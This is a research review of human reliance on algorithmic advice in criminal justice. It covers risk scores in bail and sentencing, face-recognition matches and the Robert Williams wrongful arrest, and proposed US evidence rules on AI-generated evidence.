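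Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the label's effect to teachers seeing the AI as more capable. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less capable than the colleague for both harsh and lenient grades. The teachers gave these ratings after grading the exercise, so the ratings may partly reflect the decisions they had just made.

It is also unclear how widely the difference between harsh and lenient errors applies. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* found no evidence that the type of error affected whether people followed an AI. But its participants were lay people doing a simulated medical task, and they may not have cared which kind of mistake they made, whereas a judge may care a great deal.

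### A judge against an AI

*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments in which people in Japan were asked to imagine that they were jurors in a murder case. For half the participants, an experienced judge recommended prison and an AI recommended a suspended sentence, and for the other half the recommendations were swapped. Only some versions of the case had mitigating facts. Participants chose a point on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

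| Experiment | Participants analysed | Reason for the killing | Average sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 787 | The victim had repeatedly beaten his wife | 3.43 |
| First | 787 | The wife was fed up with her husband's chronic illness | 5.20 |
| Second | 860 | The victim was terminally ill and wanted to die | 3.64 |
| Second | 860 | The mother was pressing her son to leave the house | 5.98 |

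The mitigating facts made a large difference, but swapping the judge and the AI made no significant difference in either experiment. The researchers excluded more than half of the respondents for wrong answers to questions about the text, but the swap still made no significant difference when those respondents were included.

A result that isn't statistically significant does not prove there was no effect, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, therefore reanalysed the data with equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any effect too large to be negligible. Xie counted effects below 0.20 standard deviations, or roughly half a point on the sentencing scale, as negligible.

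In the first experiment, the label had an effect of 0.015 standard deviations, and the test ruled out an effect larger than the chosen limit. In the second, the effect was −0.102 standard deviations, meaning that participants leaned slightly towards the AI's recommendation. The test narrowly failed to rule out an effect larger than the limit (p = 0.051), so this result is inconclusive. Mitigating facts changed sentences by 0.75 and 1.01 standard deviations, far more than the label did in either experiment.

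This is fairly good evidence that the participants did not strongly favour either the judge or the AI. The advice may still have influenced them, because everyone saw one recommendation for prison and one against it, and equal influences would have cancelled out.

In *Dissociated Responses to AI*, Aydin and Malle (2024) asked 196 online participants how strongly they supported parole in one case and an insanity plea in another, then showed them an argument from a human or AI legal adviser. In the parole case, an argument in favour raised support by 5.1 points on a 100-point scale, and an argument against lowered it by 8.9 points. The human and the AI were about equally persuasive in both cases.

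Participants nevertheless approved of the AI less than the human adviser. In the insanity case, for example, they gave the AI an average approval rating of 49 out of 100, compared with 59 for the human. Approval did not predict how far people changed their minds. In a second experiment with 211 people, the human and the AI argued for opposite sides and again persuaded people equally, but participants trusted the AI less, especially on moral qualities. Because the advisers gave arguments instead of only scores, people could assess the advice separately from its source.

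### How much comes from content, timing and source

The content of wrong advice seems to account for most of its influence. Judges moved towards random numbers with no authority behind them, and teachers left almost half of an obvious error in place when they thought a colleague had made it. No experiment has varied content, timing and source together, so the exact contribution of each is still unknown.

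In the experiments by Agudo and colleagues, people's own judgments were more accurate when they gave them before seeing wrong advice than after. The order did not clearly change how they used the advice while it was in front of them.

The source of a recommendation has the least consistent effect. An AI label made Greek teachers more accepting of harsh grades, but had little or no measurable effect on Japanese mock jurors or on the people who read Aydin and Malle's arguments. Together with Kennedy and Klingbeil's findings, these results suggest that the label's effect depends on the task. A court that renamed its "AI score" a "statistical estimate" might see little change in how far judges follow it, since they would still see the same number.

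## Risk scores in bail and sentencing decisions

Researchers have studied risk scores in real bail and sentencing decisions as well as in experiments. They did not plant errors in these scores, and they usually could not tell which recommendations were incorrect. The evidence is therefore much better on how often judges depart from recommendations than on whether they depart from the incorrect ones.

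### From the case file to the judge

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes how risk scores reach bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The pretrial services agency records facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges, each worth a certain number of points. The points add up to two totals, one from 0 to 30 for the risk of a new arrest and one from 0 to 73 for the risk of missing court. The software converts each total into a score from 1 to 6, and a fixed rule turns the two scores into a recommendation. The lowest scores lead to a recommendation of release without conditions, and moderate scores to one of release with regular check-ins. A 6 for the risk of a new arrest always leads to a recommendation to detain.

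The rule that turns a score into a recommendation is a policy choice. In Virginia, for example, lawmakers wanted to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, so the state's sentencing commission set the cutoff to pick out the 25% with the lowest scores. A recommendation can therefore be too harsh or too lenient even if the score is correct.

A mistaken entry that adds two points makes no difference to someone in the middle of a band, but it can move someone at the top of band 5 into band 6 and change the recommendation from release to detention. Judges respond to that change. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched.

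Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured a similar jump in Virginia. Nonviolent offenders just above the cutoff were otherwise very similar to those just below it, but they were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. This suggests that if small, unnoticed scoring errors pushed 100 people just over the cutoff, roughly six more of them would be locked up.

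Judges have some chance of catching errors. In the mid-Atlantic city, they receive a report that lists the facts behind the scores and other facts that the software ignores. In one case, the software recommended release with in-person check-ins. A pretrial officer recommended a harsher measure, noting that the defendant showed signs of mental illness and was already on release for similar charges. But judges there usually decide from the report before the hearing. The prosecutor almost never attends, and the hearing generally lasts less than five minutes, which gives a defendant little opportunity to point out a mistake.

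In Virginia, a probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheets after a conviction. If the total is below the cutoff, they tick a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. To find the score itself, a judge has to look in the pages behind the cover sheet. Nearly 90% of felony convictions come from guilty pleas, and the result is available during plea negotiations, so an error may affect the deal before the judge sees the file.

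### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran the first randomized trial of a risk score in real court decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports interim results from 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those enrolled. At the first hearing after an arrest, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The software calculated the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation in every case, but the judge saw them in about half, chosen at random.

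Only one judge took part in the study, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the participants as "judges". Raji and Liu (2025) state in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that a single judge took part and saw the scores in even-numbered cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise write that "the same human judge" decided the cases with and without the scores.

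The judge departed from slightly more than 30% of the recommendations, usually to be more lenient. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points. It had no significant effect on how often the judge imposed unnecessary cash bail or released someone who was then arrested again. The researchers also found no significant effect among men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants separately.

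The trial could easily have missed a modest effect. If the score only ever moved the judge towards its recommendation, it changed about 5.6% of decisions, or about 53 of the roughly 945 in which the judge saw it. If all of those changes had been mistakes, the error rate would have risen by only 5.6 percentage points. A mixture of good and bad changes would have had a smaller effect, which is hard to detect with so few cases.

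Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that a court following every recommendation would have imposed unnecessary cash bail considerably more often than the judge did. The judge was clearly better overall only if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then has a new arrest. If the two count equally, the comparison is inconclusive. The algorithm was not clearly better under any of the weightings the researchers tried.

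The researchers repeated the exercise with Llama 3, a language model, which made recommendations from the same facts. Following its recommendations would also have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did.

Some of this harshness may come from the rule that turns scores into recommendations, which the court could relax without changing the scores. The researchers also found that showing the judge a recommendation would help only for defendants with relatively high scores and a warning flag for violent crime. Showing recommendations only in those cases would have reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point.

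### Departures from the advice in Virginia

Virginia introduced its risk score for drug, fraud and larceny offenders statewide in July 2002. Stevenson and Doleac compared how sentences changed for these offenders and for offenders not eligible for a score. Judges followed a recommendation against jail or prison in only 44% of cases. They also gave sentences without jail or prison to 16% of the scored offenders who had no such recommendation.

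The state had hoped to lock up fewer people, but the overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders did not change. Sentences got shorter for offenders with low scores and longer for those with high scores. Judges seem to have treated an empty box as a reason to be harsher, although the scheme was meant only to encourage leniency. There was also no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Stevenson and Doleac published a later version of the study in 2024 and again found no detectable improvement in public safety or incarceration rates.

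Age explains part of this. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier terms in jail or prison added only 9. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, and judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be lenient with offenders under 23 than with older offenders who had the same score and the same recommended sentence. Introducing the scores raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 percentage points.

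These departures were not necessarily mistakes. A judge may agree that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still consider him less to blame than a 40-year-old. Researchers therefore cannot tell from reoffending data alone whether a departure from a sentencing recommendation was right. Bail decisions are easier to assess, because the law often limits judges to considering whether the defendant will miss court or commit a crime.

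The score's influence in Virginia faded over time. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk offenders who avoided jail or prison also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% later. Judges may have given the score less attention once it was no longer new, or decided that it did not help. One judge compared using it to going to a psychic. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score.

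Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports more positive results. Tulane professor Yi-Jen Ho led a study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. Recommendations for alternative punishment made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Their jail terms fell by nearly a month on average. These findings are compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's, because low-risk offenders can benefit even if everyone else receives longer sentences.

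Ho also concludes that following the recommendations reduces reoffending. About 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge accepted a recommendation for an alternative punishment, compared with 25.71% when the judge jailed the offender instead. But judges did not choose at random whom to jail. They may have rejected the advice for people who seemed more dangerous, and the higher figure could then reflect risks that the judges noticed and the score missed.

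Stevenson and Doleac's comparison around the cutoff largely avoids this problem and gives the opposite result. Offenders just above the cutoff, who were more likely to be jailed, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. This was probably at least partly because they spent more of that time locked up.

Both studies found that judges treated some Black and white offenders differently despite similar scores. Ho found that Black offenders recommended for an alternative punishment were 6% less likely to receive one than similar white offenders, and that their jail terms averaged a month longer. Stevenson and Doleac found no significant difference among offenders with the recommendation, but among those without it, Black offenders were about 3 percentage points less likely than white offenders to receive an alternative punishment.

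Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores had changed racial disparities statewide. But among the half of judges who seemed to respond most to the scores, Black defendants' sentences became about 17% longer relative to white defendants' sentences. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more willing to overlook a high score for a white defendant.

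### Judges who gain accuracy by overriding

Angelova and colleagues studied many more judges than the Dane County trial did, but did not run an experiment. They analysed 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

A lenient judge will usually see more missed hearings and new arrests than a strict one, even if both are equally good at judging risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many people would have missed hearings or been arrested again if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If that number was lower than the judge's, the judge's overrides had made the decisions less accurate.

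By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random.

The comparison with random choice is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% missed a hearing or were arrested again. The researchers estimate that this figure would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained people would have missed a hearing or been arrested again, so the judges were detaining safer people than they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the rate among the detained could plausibly have been as high as 20%.

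The more accurate judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the less accurate ones, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used. The two groups differed in how they used information the algorithm did not use. In a survey, the more accurate judges placed more importance on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges placed more importance on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little, and became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be among the more accurate judges.

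These results suggest that most of the judges relied on the algorithm too little. The results don't rule out over-reliance, because the same judge may reject good advice in one case and accept bad advice in another.

The results also seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the algorithm alone would have been harsher than the judge without being clearly more accurate. One possible explanation is that Angelova and colleagues tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants, using each judge's own release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the algorithm's actual recommendations, which depended on a threshold that may have been too strict. An algorithm can rank people well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them. The two places also used different risk assessment instruments.

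### Following advice for protection

Judges may follow a recommendation because it protects them from criticism, whether or not they think it is accurate. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. A judge can cite a low score to defend a lenient decision if the person reoffends.

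Virginia introduced a separate risk score for sex offenders that could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence. Sentences for rape nevertheless fell by about 24%, perhaps because judges felt safer being lenient when the score was low.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, as well as providing information about the defendant.

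Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and missed hearings and new arrests changed little. Their reliance on the recommendations therefore changed for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Judges who follow a score to protect themselves also have little reason to look for errors in it.

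### Whether judges rely on scores too much

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that evidence from real courts does not suggest over-reliance. They point out that judges often override recommendations, that the scores made no significant difference to errors in Dane County, and that the scores' influence declined in Virginia. They think this should ease fears of automation bias, but call for more research over longer periods. They also cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found that risk scores slightly reduced incarceration and reoffending. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

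Some evidence supports the opposite view. In experiments, wrong assessments from an AI system changed lay people's views of guilt, and sentencing demands chosen by dice changed the sentences that legal professionals gave. Probation officers and courts in the Netherlands used faulty OxRec scores for years without noticing. But judges may be harder to sway in a real case than in a short written one, and nobody knows how many Dutch decisions the faulty scores changed.

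The frequent overrides do not settle the dispute, because the judge in Dane County could have rejected mostly wrong recommendations or mostly right ones. Researchers would need separate acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations to find out which.

It is also unclear whether the score's declining influence improved decisions. If judges in Virginia stopped considering the score entirely, they avoided its mistakes but lost any useful information it contained.

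### The problem of missing outcomes

Researchers can rarely calculate those two acceptance rates because they don't know what detained people would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem. For example, a hypothetical court might have decided 1,000 bail cases with an aid that recommends release or detention.

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | People | Missed court or had a new arrest |
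|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 720 | 108 |
| Release | Detain | 80 | Unknown |
| Detain | Release | 100 | 30 |
| Detain | Detain | 100 | Unknown |

The judge overrode 18% of the recommendations. She accepted 108 wrong recommendations to release and rejected 70 wrong recommendations to detain. But we don't know how many of the 100 people she detained on the aid's advice would have stayed out of trouble, or how many of the 80 she detained against its advice would have got into trouble. Depending on the answers, she accepted between 42% and 75% of the wrong advice, and between 85% and 96% of the right advice.

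Judges may detain people for reasons that do not appear in the data, such as their manner or a detail in the police report. Researchers may therefore be wrong to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same scores. The recorded outcomes for released people are also imperfect, since many crimes never lead to an arrest.

Angelova and colleagues used differences between judges to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released almost everyone with a low score. The behaviour of those defendants indicates what similar people detained by stricter judges would have done. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extrapolated from the pattern across judges. The conclusion depends on this extrapolation, because without assumptions about the detained defendants,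 the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. A more cautious method that extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge put the share at 87% or more.

The Dane County trial needed fewer assumptions because the judge saw the scores in randomly chosen cases. Suppose the judge sees the score in 1,000 cases and doesn't see it in another 1,000. Because the cases are chosen at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of these people without the score and 580 with it, then about 20 more of them must have faced unnecessary cash bail with the score. The researcher can calculate this difference without knowing how many such people there are.

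Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same reasoning to examine overrides. The software had made a recommendation in every case, so they could compare how often the judge went against wrong recommendations for cash bail when they were visible and when they were hidden. If seeing the advice had led the judge to over-rely on it, he or she should have gone against these recommendations less often when they were visible. As in the main comparison, they found no significant difference.

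This is the most direct evidence on over-reliance from a real court. It makes a large effect on this judge less likely, but it could have missed a small one. It also cannot show what share of the wrong advice the judge accepted, because the method measures only differences.

### Seeing scores in some cases or in all

A judge who sees scores in only half of her cases may use them differently from one who sees them in every case. Raji and Liu argue that judges try to be consistent. If the scores are often missing, a judge may ignore them even when they are available, to treat all defendants the same way. The Dane County trial might then underestimate how much the scores would influence a judge who always saw them.

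Raji and Liu express this idea as a formula, which in its simplest form is

J = b + a·e

Here J is the chance that the judge follows advice that conflicts with her own view, and b is her basic willingness to do so. The share of past cases in which she saw a score is e, and a is how strongly that share affects her. Suppose b is 0.2 and a is 0.4. In a trial that shows scores in half of the cases, J is 0.4. If the court then shows them in every case, J rises to 0.6, so the trial would have measured only two-thirds of the scores' full influence.

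A trial could also overestimate that influence. A judge may be willing to detain only a limited number of people, and may start to ignore "high risk" labels if she sees too many of them. Showing scores in every case would double the number of labels and could make each one less persuasive. Judges may also lose trust in a score after seeing it make mistakes, although in bail cases they see only some of its mistakes.

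Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate what might have happened with several judges who saw scores at different rates. The estimated effect on decisions changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulation used formulas that the researchers assumed, so it shows only that the problem could be serious.

An earlier analysis of the trial found no significant sign that the scores in one case affected the judge's decisions in others. Raji and Liu reply that its test could not have detected the effect they have in mind. The test changed the order in which the judge saw scores but kept the overall share of cases with scores at about half, and their model depends on that share.

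Virginia's experience does not fit the simplest version of this model. Courts there scored most eligible offenders for years, but the scores became less influential. Judges' loss of interest or trust may have outweighed any effect of seeing the scores regularly. A better test would randomly assign judges rather than cases, so that some judges always saw scores and others never did. That would require many judges, and the Dane County test had only one.

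## Face matching and other tools for evaluating evidence

A face match can determine whom the police arrest, whereas a risk score describes someone they have already arrested. Once investigators have a name, they may show that person's photo to a witness, ask where he was at the time or search his home. Even if the match is wrong, some of what they find may seem to incriminate him, and a judge who reads the file months later may mistake it for independent confirmation.

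### How a wrong match gathers support

In October 2018, someone stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Investigators ran a blurry still from the shop's security video through face recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photo of a local man, Robert Williams. A detective put the photo in a six-photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had never seen the thief in person. The contractor picked Williams. Police arrested him in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

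The police had a software match and a witness's identification, but the identification depended on the match. The software had picked Robert Williams out of a huge database because his photo resembled the man in the video. Anyone who compared the video with six photos was likely to pick him for the same reason, whether or not he was the thief. Even an eyewitness who had seen the thief in the shop could have made this mistake, because the software searches for people who look like the thief.

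In 2024, Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 to settle his lawsuit. The city also agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone because of a face match alone, or because of a line-up that directly follows one.

### What a match means after a database search

Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity is above a chosen threshold, the software reports a match. With a lower threshold, it finds more culprits but also more innocent people who look like them. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software reports as a match.

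Suppose the police search a database of one million faces with software that has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. About ten innocent people will match. If the culprit is also in the database and the software finds him, the search will return about eleven matches, and each has about a one in eleven chance of being the culprit before the police consider any other evidence.

The police usually don't know whether the culprit is in the database. If the software finds him in only half of searches, 100 searches will produce about 50 right matches and 1,000 wrong ones. Separate evidence can greatly improve the odds that a match is right, for example if the police know that the culprit was in a certain town that day and that only one in 50 people in the database was there.

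| Situation | Right matches per search | Wrong matches per search | Chance that a given match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software finds the culprit | 1 | 10 | 1 in 11 (9%) |
| The software finds the culprit in half of searches | 0.5 | 10 | 1 in 21 (5%) |
| The software finds the culprit, and location rules out 98% of innocent people | 1 | 0.2 | 5 in 6 (83%) |

Location helps this much because it is independent of the culprit's appearance. A witness who picks the matched person from a line-up adds far less, because all eleven people resemble the culprit.

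The same software gives much stronger evidence when the police already suspect one person for other reasons and compare only that person's photo with the still. An innocent suspect would then have a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching. In either case, an expert could truthfully tell a jury that the software wrongly matches only one pair in 100,000. After a database search, though, jurors could easily take this to mean that the defendant is almost certainly guilty.

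Real searches are more complicated than this example. The closest match is more likely to be right than the others, and the false match rate depends on the quality of the image. Police software often returns a ranked list of a fixed length, so someone will be at the top even if the culprit isn't in the database. A similarity value is also not a probability, so an investigator can't treat it like the 75% certainty that legal professionals saw in Kennedy's warrant experiment.

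### How well people check the software

Police forces usually say that a face match is only a lead and that a person has to check it. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) tested how well people do this with pairs of photos. They recruited 160 members of the American public online. Each participant judged whether each of 40 pairs showed the same person, then judged another 40 pairs after being shown the answers from simulated face recognition software. The researchers based these answers on those of a real system but added errors, so that the software was right on 38 of the 40 pairs. They told participants it was 95% accurate.

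With the software's help, participants' average accuracy rose from 82% to 91%, but the software alone would have scored 95%. The averages imply that a typical participant corrected about 1.1 of the software's 2 errors and overturned about 2.6 of its 38 correct answers.

Before they used the software, 130 participants said they trusted it to help them and 30 said they did not. Carragher and colleagues compared how the two groups did on the pairs that the software got wrong. Each person saw two of these pairs without the software's answer and two with it.

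| Group | People | Average correct out of 2, without the software's answer | Average correct out of 2, with its wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the software | 130 | 1.55 | 1.06 |
| Did not trust it | 30 | 1.57 | 1.33 |

Both groups did worse when they saw the wrong answer, and the drop was larger among people who trusted the software. Carragher and colleagues call this preliminary evidence. They had not planned the analysis, each person saw only two errors, and the difference between the groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044).

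Trusting the software was still a good strategy overall because it was right so often. People who trusted it improved by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the others. Some people used it selectively, and 15 of the 160 got every pair right. The 74 people who equalled or beat the software had been more accurate than the rest when working alone (86% compared with 79%), so skill at comparing faces seems to help.

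Participants accepted about 44% of the software's errors. If an investigator checking the list in the database example accepted the same share of the ten innocent people, four or five of them would remain. Even if the culprit also stayed on the list, each remaining match would have only about a one in six chance of being right. This estimate is rough and could be too high or too low, because half of the software's errors in the experiment were matches it had missed, and because a search of a million faces produces closer lookalikes than most tests do.

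Carragher and colleagues cite research showing that people whose jobs involve comparing faces are not always more accurate than the public, and that training rarely helps much. Forensic facial examiners, who compare faces for criminal investigations, are an exception and perform very well.

A study of fingerprint examiners found that experts can still be swayed by how software presents its results. When police search a fingerprint database, the computer returns a ranked list of similar prints, and an examiner compares them with the print from the crime scene. In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 of these lists as part of their normal casework, and varied where the matching print appeared.

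The matching print's position in the computer's ranked list affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or called the comparison inconclusive. They were also more likely to identify the wrong person when that person's print was near the top, even if the right print was further down. The examiners seem to have let the ranking affect a judgment they were supposed to make from the prints, like the lay people whose guilt judgments changed when they saw an AI's assessment first. This is some of the best evidence on practising experts, because the researchers knew the right answers and changed only the order of the prints.

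### Lie detection with and without a stated accuracy

Users may rely on a tool less if they know that it performs badly. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* with a lie-detection task. They used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth.

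Each participant read five transcripts and earned money for picking the honest contestant. They then saw the choice that the language model GPT-4 had made for each transcript and could keep their own answer or switch. GPT-4 had chosen correctly for 74 of 132 transcripts (56%). The researchers selected transcripts it had got right or wrong so that its advice was correct 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. They told only some participants how accurate the advice was.

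| Adviser's accuracy | Result when participants did not know it | Result when participants knew it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Worse than their own first answers | No drop in accuracy |
| 40% | Slightly worse, but possibly by chance | No improvement |
| 60% | Better than their own first answers | Better than their own first answers |

Guessing at random would be right 33% of the time, so the worst adviser, which was right only 20% of the time, was less accurate than guessing. A participant who knew this could still have benefited from its advice by picking one of the other two contestants, who had an average chance of 40% each of being the correct choice.

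Bhattacharya and colleagues found that people relied too much on the two weaker advisers because they expected AI to detect lies better than these advisers did. The adviser with 60% accuracy met their expectations, so knowing its accuracy made little difference.

The three advisers are harder to compare with each other because each came with different transcripts. People working alone scored below chance on the transcripts that came with the worst adviser and above chance on the others, which suggests that the contestants who fooled the AI also fooled people. Carragher and colleagues report that software and people also tend to make mistakes on the same pairs of faces. A human check is therefore likely to be weakest when the software is wrong, even if the checker is careful and independent.

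The experiment was about lies in online discussions, not testimony, and a court would rarely have such a precise accuracy figure for the kind of case before it.

### A coding fault in a breath test

Like the Dutch probation service, police in New Jersey used faulty software in criminal cases. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered the Alcotest 7110, a device that police used to measure the alcohol in drivers' breath. Experts examining its source code found a programming error that could produce a wrong result when a driver gave a third breath sample. The court ruled that the device was generally reliable but ordered that the error be corrected.

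Police needed a third sample only when the first two readings were too far apart, so a routine check with two samples would never have triggered the fault. An officer who followed every instruction had no way to discover it. The experts found it only because the litigation gave them access to the source code. Most drivers who fail a breath test have neither the money nor the legal right to arrange such a review.

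### The case for admitting software evidence

Excluding software from court would still leave errors, because the court would then rely more on people's judgments. Carragher and colleagues report that an average person gets 10% to 30% of comparisons wrong in standard tests with unfamiliar faces. People also do worse when they are tired or in a hurry. The best face recognition software is more than 99.9% accurate with high-quality images, but this comparison overstates the software's advantage, because the tests for people deliberately use difficult pairs.

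A good tool can also protect innocent people. If software shows that a suspect's face does not match the one in the video, the police may drop a case that a mistaken eyewitness started. A court that excluded all such evidence would lose these benefits.

The strongest results come when a person and the software decide independently and someone then combines their answers. This can raise accuracy significantly, according to research that Carragher and colleagues cite. Experiments in which people see the software's answer before deciding have produced smaller gains.

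This supports admitting a tool whose accuracy researchers have measured under conditions similar to those in the case. It gives much less support for admitting a match from a blurry still based on tests with sharp photos.

### The proposed American rule

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in US federal courts. A party that calls an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the court, and that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. If the expert used software, the court can also examine the software's reliability.

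The rule does not clearly apply when nobody testifies as an expert. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules, gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on face recognition software and has no idea how it works. In work presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

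To close this gap, the committee published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025. The rule would have applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. Public comments were divided. In *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, an article for the law firm Proskauer, Maya Williams (2026) reports that the Justice Department believed that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative future need. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

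Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some also worried that the rule would encourage parties to use software instead of human experts. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that the existing rules already allow this.

The committee revised the draft in May 2026. The new version covers only artificial intelligence, requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. Furman's report also includes a draft explanatory note with questions for judges to consider:

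- Does the training data represent the population involved in the case?
- Has anyone validated the system in circumstances similar to the case?
- Have people independent of the developer evaluated it?
- Does the other side have enough information about how it works?

These questions would expose many of the problems with face matches and risk scores. A judge who asked about validation, for example, would learn whether the vendor had tested its software on blurry security footage or only on passport photos. The note also suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it, since nobody can cross-examine a machine.

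The rule is not in force and may never be. In May 2026, the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment and to consult technology experts first. The committee above it also took no action in June, according to Proskauer's article. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes that the drafting committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their AI project. Bellin writes that the states have not agreed on a solution either.

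Bellin proposes to treat statements by AI as hearsay. Witnesses generally cannot repeat in court what another person told them, and the same would apply to what an AI told them, with exceptions for more trustworthy statements. The committee considered the hearsay rule a poor fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and an AI cannot be cross-examined. But courts exclude hearsay largely because they cannot question the person who made the statement, so the inability to cross-examine an AI is also an argument for Bellin's approach.

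Neither proposal would have helped Robert Williams much, because both concern evidence at trial and his case never reached trial. Many defendants plead guilty, and prosecutors may never present a face match to a jury if they have a witness who identified the same person. The revised Rule 707 might also not cover faults in ordinary software. It defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and a court might decide that a breath test or a set of accounts makes none of these.

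### The English presumption and the Post Office convictions

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer's output to prove first that the computer was operating properly. Parliament repealed that section following a 1997 report by the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the Law Commission's conclusions were wrong.

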